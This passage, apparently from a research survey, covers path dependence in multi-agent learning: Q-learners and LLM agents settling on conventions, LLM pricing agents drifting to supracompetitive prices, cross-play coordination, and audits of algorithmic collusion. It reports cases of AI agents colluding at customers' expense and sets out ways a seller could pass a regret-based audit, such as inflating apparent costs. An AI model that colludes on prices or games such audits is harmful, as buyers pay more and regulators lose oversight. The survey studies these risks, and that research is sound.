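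*Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) removed the information about strangers. Twenty Q-learners played the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for 20 rounds per episode. After each round, either partner could leave, and both were then paired at random with available partners. Agents could behave differently in the first round with a partner than in later ones.

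They quickly learned to defect against strangers, and for a while they moved towards defection in later rounds too. They then learned to leave partners who kept defecting. Once this was common, most agents switched to cooperation or tit-for-tat from the second round on. After five million episodes, about 75% of games ended in mutual cooperation. With random matching, the agents learned to defect and did not recover. (Random reshuffling worked for Merrill and McAvoy's agents, but those played a whole repeated game with each partner.)

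Starting each new partnership with a defection makes switching partners less rewarding, but this alone is not enough to deter exploitation. An agent that defects once and then cooperates with the same partner earns 1 + 19 × 3 = 58 per episode. One that exploits each partner in the second round and then moves on would earn 10 × (1 + 5) = 60 if every new partner cooperated then. However, cooperators tend to stay together, so most agents looking for a partner are defectors. If fewer than 95% of new partners cooperate in the second round, moving on earns less than staying.

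Universal defection remains an equilibrium even when agents can leave, because a lone cooperator gains nothing. But the freedom to leave makes a cooperative outcome possible, and agents that keep exploring have a way to reach it. More flexible strategies did not help. When agents could also treat the second round differently from later ones, most defected twice before cooperating, and mutual cooperation reached only about 60%.

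### Agents with different owners

An owner acting alone can change its own agent's rewards, value estimates and starting policy. In the Stag Hunt, it has a selfish reason to do so, since its agent eventually earns 4 instead of 3 if the partner also learns to hunt stag. Until then, the agent may hunt alone and earn nothing, and Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that selfish play is better against a partner that doesn't adapt. Changing one agent can also be enough in the Climb game. If an optimistic agent always chooses the first action, an ordinary learner does best by choosing it too.

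Reward exchange requires every agent's owner to commit to it. Anastassacos and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to impose cooperative rewards on all agents in a decentralised system. Owners could share actual profits, as Willis and colleagues suggest for countries that fish the same waters. But if competing firms shared profits, their pricing agents would have less reason to undercut each other, and customers would pay more. Inequity aversion requires agents to observe each other's rewards, and Pareto Actor-Critic requires joint training, so both are better suited to agents under common control than to competitors.

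Partner choice requires less from the owners. A marketplace operator can let agents leave a partner without knowing or changing anyone's rewards, and in Russell and colleagues' version the operator does not have to publish past behaviour. However, agents need other partners to choose from, so this would not help two firms that are the only sellers in a market.

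## Language-model agents and the history they share

With language-model agents, a designer can also change behaviour by changing the text an agent reads before it acts.

### Weights and context

Past interactions can affect a language model's behavior in two ways. Training on them can change the model's weights, as it did for the naive learners in the ShapeLLM experiments. If the weights stay fixed, past interactions affect the model only through its context (the text in its prompt), which might include a list of earlier rounds or notes the model wrote for itself. Weis and colleagues' agents used their context to adapt to their partners within each episode.

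In the second route, the agent's memory takes the place of the Q-table or the policy parameters. The model is a fixed rule that turns the memory into action probabilities, and each encounter adds to the memory. Play is path dependent if groups with the same model, instructions and game reach different outcomes because they started with different memories or had different early encounters. Deleting the memory resets the agent, whereas a change in the weights affects every later conversation.

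### A convention from separate encounters

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether agents that meet only in pairs settle on a common convention. In its naming game, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Agents start with empty memories, and each agent's prompt then lists its last five encounters but does not mention that the agent belongs to a larger group.

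The main experiments used 24 agents, ten letters and four models (three versions of Llama, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Every agent in a group ran on the same model. At first most encounters failed, and several letters were about equally popular. Then one letter pulled ahead, and soon the whole group used it. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed on a letter.

All letters give the same payoff, so payoffs can't determine which one the agents settle on. Chance played a part, because runs with identical settings ended with different letters. But some letters won much more often than others, and the most frequent winners differed between models. This happened even with Claude and Llama 2, whose agents had shown no preference among the ten letters when their memories were empty.

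To find out where this collective bias comes from, Flint Ashery and colleagues limited the choice to Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent picks M 50.8% of the time in its first encounter, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, but 56.3% of the time in its third. The increase comes from how the agent reacts to mixed experience. Suppose two agents have each had one success, one with Q and the other with M, and then fail to match when they meet. The Q user switches to M with probability 0.936, while the M user switches to Q with probability 0.841 and so keeps M with probability 0.159. The expected number of M users in the pair therefore rises from 1 to 0.936 + 0.159, or about 1.1. Small gains like this add up over many encounters, and the population usually settles on M.

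Flint Ashery and colleagues then tested whether committed agents could overturn a group's convention. They filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one letter and added committed agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to switch the whole group ranged from 2% with Llama 3, or about one agent in 48, to 67% with Llama 2. It was higher when the group had settled on the letter that usually wins. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the letter that usually loses without any committed agents. For most models, the threshold is the share that overturned the convention within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might succeed with more time.

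Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may recognise a coordination game from their training data and reproduce its known result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the models, when asked, assume they are playing a single partner. Always repeating the first successful letter would suit that game, but it would prevent a group from agreeing if different pairs started with different letters. Recognising the game also doesn't determine which letter an agent should choose. The objection matters for whether the behaviour is spontaneous, but less for path dependence, because early encounters still help determine which letter wins even if the agents learned their rule from training data.

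### Small groups and large ones

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied much larger groups by replacing the model with a lookup table. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can be in 1,365 memory states. The researchers extracted each model's word probabilities for every state and used the table to simulate the game, after checking that these simulations closely matched play by the models themselves.

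In small groups, whichever word took an early lead often spread to everyone. As groups grew, the same word won in more of the runs, and above some size it won every run in which the group reached agreement. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the group grew. The size at which chance stopped affecting which word won ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

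For very large groups, Flint and colleagues derived an equation of the same kind as those for the Stag Hunt. If xₖ is the share of agents in memory state k, then

xₖ′ = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j),

where Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first term counts agents leaving state k, and the sum counts those arriving. In most cases, either agreement on the stronger word is the only stable point, or agreement on each word is stable and has its own basin of attraction.

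Large groups are therefore predictable, but they can still be path dependent. The simulations all started with empty memories, and chance events average out in a large group, so the same start leads to the same word. If agreement on either word is stable, a large group that already uses the weaker word will keep using it.

### Which results carry over

This is good evidence that basins of attraction and stable points also describe agents whose weights never change. The long-run theory also partly applies. If memory is finite and every word keeps some probability in every memory state, a group's starting point eventually stops affecting its behavior, as with other agents that never stop exploring. But the rate of exploration depends on the state, as in Bergin and Lipman's objection. A Llama 3.1 agent tries M about 1.1% of the time after two successes with Q, but tries Q only 0.1% of the time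 after two successes with M. If an agent copies notes from one period to the next, they can also preserve information about early events long after those events have dropped out of the listed history.

Other results may not apply to language-model agents. The convergence theorems for policy gradient concern agents that adjust their parameters towards higher reward, and a model with fixed parameters does not necessarily respond to its context in a way that increases reward. Lock-in among Q-learners depended on exploration fading, but the experimenters here kept the model's sampling randomness constant. The theorems on cycling and chaos assume particular update formulas, and none of the studies in this section tests whether language models follow those formulas closely enough for the theorems to apply.

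In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) compared the choices of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents with standard learning rules. Fictitious play, a belief-based rule that responds to what partners have recently done, predicted the agents' choices better than a rule based on each agent's own past rewards. This suggests that results about belief-based learners are a better guide to language-model agents than results about Q-learners, at least in games where all agents want to match each other's choices.

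### Network shape and memory length

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert mainly studied what happens when agents can meet only their neighbours. They placed 16 agents on each of eight networks in which every agent has three neighbours, and gave them ten letters and a memory of 2, 5 or 10 encounters. They ran each of the 24 combinations of network and memory length 18 times, with 1,600 encounters per run. Four of the networks are decentralised, with short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four, which they call centralised, have longer paths and often tight local clusters.

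| | Memory of 2 | Memory of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters until a decentralised network settles | 419 | 615 |
| Encounters until a centralised network settles | 926 | 190 |
| Final matching rate, decentralised | 99.6% | 85.2% |
| Final matching rate, centralised | 94.2% | 89.1% |

A network has settled when the number of letters in use stays close to its final level, which may be more than one. Centralised networks with long memories settled fastest, but by splitting into groups that used different letters. Longer memory left more letters in use in both kinds of network.

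Such a split can be an equilibrium. An agent that shares a letter with two of its three neighbours earns an average of (100 + 100 − 50)/3 = 50 points per encounter. If it switched to the third neighbour's letter, its average would fall to 0. Agents on the border between two clusters therefore have no reason to change, although everyone would do better with a single letter. Agents that connected different parts of a network matched less often than others, and the difference was larger with longer memories, which retain more of the conflicting experience.

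A designer who measured only how often pairs match could miss the split. The centralised networks with a memory of 10 matched in 89% of encounters while still using several letters.

### The order of past prices

In the naming game, history helps determine which equilibrium the agents reach. In *When Machines Meet Each Other*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which history should not matter. Fifty GPT-5 agents decide whether to join something that becomes more valuable as more agents join. An agent's payoff from joining is θ + βN − p, where θ is its private value (from 0 to 49), N is the number who join, β is the strength of the network effect and p is the price. Each agent predicts N before deciding.

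In the benchmark equilibrium, every agent predicts N correctly, and about (50 − p)/(1 − β) agents join. With β = 0.75 and a price p of 42.49, about 30 agents join. Because β is below 1, each price has only one such equilibrium, and it does not depend on earlier prices.

Liu and colleagues showed the agents the same six prices in four different orders, with a short, medium or long record of past rounds. In a fifth treatment, the agents had no history. The table gives the root mean square error in the predicted number of participants.

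| Order of prices | β = 0.25, short history | β = 0.25, long history | β = 0.75, short history | β = 0.75, long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily rising | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Steadily falling | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Swinging, towards the middle | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Swinging, towards the extremes | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |

Without history, the errors were 6.7 and 14.0. A record of one round therefore made predictions worse in three of the four orders, probably because agents relied too much on participation at a very different price. Longer records helped in every order, but much less when prices swung back and forth and the network effect was strong.

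The differences are large, but the evidence for them is weaker than it would be with 50 independent agents. The study's regressions use 7,800 predictions, which is 26 treatments times six prices times 50 agents, so each treatment was apparently run only once. Agents in the same run see the same past participation, so their errors are not independent. Repeated runs would show how much of each difference is due to chance.

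### Pricing agents and their instructions

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past periods, and wrote plans and insights that it read in the next period. The agents did not know the demand function and could not communicate with each other. A run lasted 300 periods, whereas the Q-learners needed hundreds of thousands.

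Fish and colleagues instructed all agents to maximise long-run profit and ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. The first version added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability", and the second added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to substantially higher prices and near-monopoly profits. Agents with the first version also knew, when asked, that lower prices increase sales, so the second version did not work by giving agents new information. The main findings held with GPT-5.2.

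The wording is part of the agent's rule, so its effect is not path dependence. In a second experiment, more relevant to history, Fish and colleagues returned finished runs to an early period and edited one agent's notes. They replaced its plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war and erased its insights. The agent then set a substantially higher price. The model, the instructions and the record of past prices were unchanged, so the difference came from the notes. However, a higher price after one change does not establish that the market would settle at a higher level.

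Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Average prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first wording and 29% with the second, and were rarely close to the monopoly level. These results also suggest some path dependence. Under the same wording, some pairs ended above the competitive price and others below it, while the two firms within a pair usually charged similar prices. Runs with the same wording differed only in the currency unit and by chance.

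Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not remove the problem. Charging firms expected damages for high prices brought prices close to the competitive level and eliminated the significant difference between the two wordings. Adding a third seller that priced at random had the strongest effect. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), by contrast, an instruction to avoid collusion alone pushed prices below the competitive equilibrium, almost to cost. The effect of a warning evidently depends on the model, the market or the exact words.

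*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that prices also depend on how the software presents actions and history, whether agents can see rivals' prices, and what kind of opponent they face. In some set-ups, prices stayed high even when the firms sold identical products, although standard learning algorithms usually reach the competitive price in such markets. An auditor therefore can't predict prices from the model and the prompt alone.

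### An attempt to leave only one equilibrium

Language-model agents that work together on a task can also have several workable conventions, such as dividing the problem up or debating a single answer. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, argue that teams of agents often fail to beat one strong model with several attempts because nothing determines which convention they follow. To fix this, they reward each agent for keeping its choices somewhat random, and the weight on this reward is called the temperature. If this reward outweighs the agents' influence on each other, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and learning converges to it.

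One version of DICE learns which prompts to give the models and leaves their weights fixed, while the other fine-tunes the weights. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, the prompting version scored 4.3 percentage points higher on average than comparable prompting methods, and the fine-tuning version scored 8.5 points higher than comparable fine-tuning methods.

A unique equilibrium can still be a bad one. In the Stag Hunt, the randomness term adds a curvature of at least 4T, where T is the temperature, and each player's influence on the other's slope is 4, so the corresponding condition guarantees a single equilibrium when T exceeds 1. That equilibrium is the hare outcome, as with smooth Q-learning at high exploration rates. At T = 1, each player hunts the stag only about 6% of the time.

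Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can be too conservative for large language models, and treat it mainly as a design principle. The benchmark gains show that the method is useful, but they could come from better prompts or training rather than from a unique equilibrium. A more direct test would be to start the same team from several conventions and check whether it always ends up with the same one.

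### Shared training data as a starting point

Models from different companies learn from overlapping data, so agents with different owners may start with similar behavior. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave two other models 240 of the decisions their Gemini agents had faced. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as the Gemini agents in 95% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 94%, compared with 10% by chance. If this shared starting behavior lies in the basin of a bad equilibrium, many separate deployments could reach that equilibrium, as nearly all pairs of naive learners did in the ShapeLLM Stag Hunt.

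Agents that behave alike can still behave badly. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and all but the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. Similarity between agents can also harm outsiders, such as buyers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, pairs of identical, patient agents kept prices high, and the collusion weakened when the agents differed.

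Similar starting points can still lead to different outcomes. Flint and colleagues found that four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". Models that agree on most individual decisions can still react differently to mixed experience, and repeated encounters amplify the difference.

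Agents may also behave differently if they are told they are alike. Kundu and colleagues told each of nine models how similar its partner was to it, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Six moved from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at high similarity. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%.

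## Forecasting which outcome deployed agents will reach

Learning agents may settle, switch between equilibria, cycle or behave chaotically, and each case allows a different kind of forecast. Bichler and colleagues note that there is no comprehensive theory of which case to expect when pricing agents learn together. A forecaster therefore has to rely on simulations and records of how agents have behaved.

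### What one can forecast

| Behaviour of the learners | Possible forecast | Example from earlier sections |
|---|---|---|
| All likely starting points lie in one basin | The outcome itself | Smooth Q-learners in the Stag Hunt with an exploration rate of 0.5 end up hunting hares |
| Several basins, with no switching afterwards | A probability for each outcome | Gradient learners reach Stag from 12.5% of uniformly random starts |
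| Continued switching between equilibria | The share of time at each, and the average wait before a switch | With 5% mistakes, ten hunters leave Stag after about 87 periods and Hare after about 620 million |
| A cycle | The average and the range | In Matching Pennies, the probability of heads averages one half |
| Chaos | The long-run average, and perhaps the next few rounds | The share of drivers on road 1 averages 0.6 but varies unpredictably from day to day |

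The same number can be the probability of an outcome or the share of time agents spend in it, and these affect customers differently. If 30% of pairs of pricing agents lock in at high prices, the customers of those pairs always overpay and other customers never do. If every pair charges high prices 30% of the time, all regular customers sometimes overpay.

A forecaster who doesn't know which case applies may still be able to bound the outcome. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each cooperative move earns a player at least 1 less than defecting would. A player whose average regret is at most 0.05 therefore cooperates in at most 5% of rounds, whatever its learning rule. In the Stag Hunt, a limit on regret is much less informative, because both players have zero regret whether they both hunt stag or both hunt hare.

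### What a few runs show

Suppose all the runs in an experiment end the same way. If another outcome has probability p, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound on p, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs that all agree | Another outcome could still have a probability of up to |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
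| 299 | 1% |

Yasir and colleagues trained five pairs in each version of their grid Stag Hunt, and in three versions no pair learned to hunt. In any one of those versions, the true chance of hunting could still be as high as 45%. In the ShapeLLM Stag Hunt, nine of ten runs ended with both players hunting hares, but the true chance of a different outcome could be as high as 39%.

Even a small probability of a bad outcome matters when many copies of an agent are in use. If 1% of pairs reach a bad outcome, the chance that at least one of 100 independent pairs does so is 63%.

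These bounds apply only to the conditions the experimenter simulated. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, repeated the Q-learning pricing experiment 250 times at each of eight cost levels. When each unit cost 1.3, the two firms settled on the same price in 68% of runs, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. When each unit cost 1.0, they did so in only 32%. The competitive and monopoly profits were the same in both cases, because product quality rose with cost. But all firms chose from the same list of 20 prices, and at the lower cost almost every price on the list was above the competitive one. A detail of the price list can therefore change the probabilities substantially.

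Averaging over runs can also produce a forecast that matches none of them. In Chicken, a driver who goes straight in half the runs and swerves in the other half averages a payoff of 4.5. This is close to the expected payoff of 4.67 at the mixed equilibrium, although no run ended there. Adding seeds only narrows the confidence interval around 4.5. Counting how many runs reached each outcome avoids this problem.

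### Partners from separate runs

Agents from separate training runs can earn identical rewards but learn incompatible conventions. Cross-play can reveal this by pairing them.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, each earns 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent that trains with a copy of itself learns to choose one of the nine better levers and earns 1. Two such agents from separate runs match only one time in nine, so they earn 0.11 on average. They would do better if both chose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

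Other-Play leads agents to choices of this kind. During training, it randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the game, separately for each agent. Conventions that depend on specific labels fail, so the agents have to find one that doesn't depend on them.

Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The colours are interchangeable, so two groups can easily attach different meanings to the same hint. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each training method, using three seeds for each of four network designs.

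| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an added task of predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Nobody could have predicted the second column of scores from the first. Cross-play scores with other agents also poorly predicted scores with people. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, averaging 15.75 and 9.15 respectively. The same self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed.

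Other-Play has two further limits. Some private conventions survive relabelling, such as using a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Designers must also know which parts of the game are interchangeable, and these are computationally hard to find, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. They instead trained a series of agents, each learning to play with the one before it, and got competitive results by training them all at once.

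Agents from different companies will also differ in their code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by training Other-Play agents with 22 variants of the software, using eight seeds for each, in the cooperative game Yokai. They discarded eleven variants whose agents played badly even with their training partners. Agents from the other eleven scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from different ones. Varying only the seed was therefore enough to test competent Other-Play agents in this game, but the study covered no other game or coordination method.

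Cross-play results need careful statistics, because a single agent affects many scores. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and if three of them are weak, as in one of the variants, 18 of those pairs include a weak agent. Wolski and colleagues therefore used each seed in only one pairing per variant when estimating the margin of error. They also found that scores clustered around several values, so an experiment with few seeds could miss a cluster.

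### Pricing agents that meet new rivals

Firms have good reason to train pricing agents before deploying them, because learning can be slow. The agents that Eschenbaum and colleagues studied took more than two million periods on average to converge. But an agent trained in advance then faces rivals it has never played against.

During training, these agents averaged profit gains of 70% to 87%, where 100% is the monopoly profit. Eschenbaum and colleagues then switched off learning and paired agents from separate runs with the same costs. Average profits fell to about the competitive level and did not recover. If the new rival also had different costs, the profit gain was on average 72% lower than in training.

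The agents had learned strategies that worked only with their training partners. Even when two training runs settled on the same high price, their agents had learned to punish undercutting differently. When agents from different runs were paired, one agent's response to a price cut might not lead the other back to the high price. High prices returned if the agents kept learning, but Eschenbaum and colleagues consider this too slow to be practical in a real market.

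Simpler agents, which could see only their own last price, carried their behaviour over to new rivals, so those that had learned high prices in training kept them. But these agents can't react to a rival's price cut unless they continue to learn, so their high prices are a case of spurious collusion.

A firm can also decide which trained agent to deploy and how fast it should keep learning. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) treats these decisions as a game between firms.

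1. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners and sorted the 1,000 policies by how well each did with its training partner and against an opponent that plays a best response to it.
2. They defined ten options, each combining a learning rate with a type of starting policy: less colluding, colluding, robustly colluding or random.
3. They drew policies for each pair of options, excluding partners that had trained together, and simulated 10,000 periods. At one price change every 15 minutes, this is about three months.
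4. They used the average profits as payoffs and looked for Nash equilibria in the choice of option.

When both firms had a unit cost of 1, their choice of agents had more than one equilibrium, so the equilibrium selection problem reappears at this stage. In one equilibrium, both firms deployed colluding policies with a high learning rate and achieved about 70% of the possible profit gain. In another, they randomised among three options and achieved about 50%.

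The results also depended on costs and the agents' initial estimates of future profit. High prices did not persist when one firm's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of about 76% with an even larger cost difference, but their two firms used the same learning settings. Collusion also declined when agents started with pessimistic estimates.

Luo and colleagues repeated the exercise with agents based on the language model GPT-5-mini, using six strategies, four price levels and 50 periods. Two strategies formed equilibria with prices close to the monopoly level. In both, the agent's prompt included a record of earlier play against either tit-for-tat or a robustly colluding Q-learner. Agents without such a record charged the competitive price unless the game began at high prices. Forecasting how a language-model agent will price therefore requires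 knowing what record of earlier play is in its prompt.

These are equilibria only among the options on the list, and a firm might do better with an option that nobody simulated. Carissimo and colleagues found only one equilibrium in the game between designers that they studied, with prices close to competitive. Their agents started untrained, and the lower-priced firm won all the customers, whereas Luo and colleagues used trained agents and differentiated products. It isn't clear which of these differences explains the disagreement.

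### Audits based on behaviour

A regulator who can't predict how pricing agents will behave can still audit them afterward. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit based on calibrated regret, which is how much more a seller could have earned per period by replacing each price it used with a better one, if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. If two firms in the Prisoner's Dilemma always charge the High price, each has a regret of 2, because undercutting would have earned 5 instead of 3.

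The audit can be done without knowing the learning rule, and its result doesn't depend on why prices are high. Firms that punish undercutting would fail it, and so would firms that never learned that undercutting is profitable. The audit therefore avoids the dispute over whether collusion is genuine or spurious.

A comparison with only the best single price would be too lenient. In one of the paper's examples, a seller can recognise customers who value both products at no more than 0.5. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, but it would have gained by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

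An auditor also has to estimate what other prices would have earned. The 2024 version requires sellers to charge every possible price with some probability and to record those probabilities. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes this requirement. For prices that a seller never charges, its audit assumes the sales that would make the seller's regret highest while still fitting the data.

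A seller can pass the audit by appearing to have higher costs than it does. Suppose it sells 6 units at a price of 8 and would have sold 10 at a price of 6. If each unit costs 2, it earned 36 and could have earned 40 at the lower price, so its regret is 4. If each unit costs 4, it earned 24 and would have earned only 20 at the lower price, so its regret is zero. An auditor who can't rule out a cost of 3 or more has to pass this seller. In the 2025 paper's simulations, Q-learners that charged high prices had high estimated regret when the auditor knew their costs precisely, but low estimated regret when the auditor allowed for costs far above the true ones.

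The audit also tests one run, not the algorithm that produced it. Hartline and colleagues consider a seller who tosses a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm, and who passes if the coin selects the competitive one. They show that no audit based only on observed data can prevent this. When learning is path dependent, chance during training can have the same effect as the coin. After a single clean run, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of another outcome is still 95%, so passing the audit is weak evidence about how the same algorithm will behave in the next market.

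Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, use a different test, which checks for retaliation by comparing how an agent behaves after its rival cooperates with how it behaves after its rival defects. They measure the difference by the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. If an agent charges the High price 90% of the time after cooperation and 20% of the time after defection, the distance is 0.7. They proved that when credible threats of punishment sustain collusion, this distance must exceed a positive minimum that depends on the payoffs and the discount factor.

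The two tests would give the following results for pairs of firms in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Behaviour of both firms | Calibrated regret | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always charge Low | 0 | 0 |
| Always charge High, whatever the rival does | 2 | 0 |
| Charge High and play tit-for-tat | 2 | 1 |

The retaliation test misses the second case, which may be common. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) found that firms running independent pricing experiments with standard algorithms can often reach seemingly collusive prices. The theorem also assumes that agents would find it worthwhile to carry out their punishments, but Luo and colleagues found no evidence of such credible threats among their trained pairs. An innocent firm could also fail the test if it cuts its price because it expects a rival's price cut to last. If neither firm ever cuts its price, the records contain no retaliation to measure,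 so the auditor would have to force a price cut.

Sivachandran and Paleja also use the distance to prevent collusion, by reducing the agent's reward in proportion to it during training. Combined with a second measure that steers agents towards competitive play, this penalty substantially reduced collusion among Q-learners in two kinds of market, and among deep Q-networks in one. However, this approach requires control over training, which a regulator usually lacks.

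### Evidence from agents in real use

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses two problems that could make a forecast outdated. The first is selection pressure, which means that the way people train and choose agents can favour undesirable behaviour. If owners keep replacing their less profitable agents, for example, probabilities estimated with the old mixture no longer apply. The second is that systems adapting to each other can produce dangerous feedback loops and become unpredictable. Feedback can also make stable learning unstable, as heavier traffic did for the drivers choosing between two roads.

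The best field evidence on pricing comes from the German petrol stations mentioned earlier. According to Bichler and colleagues, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose by 28% in local markets with two competing stations when both adopted pricing software. Prices did not change at stations without local competitors, which suggests that the increase came from the interaction between the programs. But an average increase of 28% could reflect a moderate rise in every market or a large rise in only some. It also doesn't show whether the same stations would have reached lower prices from a different starting point. We can't simply apply the Q-learning results to such markets either, since Bichler and colleagues note little evidence that sellers widely use Q-learning.

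Two well-known legal cases involving pricing software are not evidence that separate learners reached high prices on their own. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, alleging that its rent-setting software let landlords share confidential information. In Britain, an investigation found that online poster sellers had used simple pricing algorithms to carry out a cartel.

The 2026 studies by Wolski and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and Sivachandran and Paleja all use simulations. Luo and colleagues say it is unclear whether collusion would persist under realistic conditions. None of the studies in this section compares a forecast made before deployment with the equilibrium the deployed agents reached. A marketplace operator could make this comparison by recording a probability for each outcome in advance, then starting some pairs of agents with empty memories and others with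 different histories.
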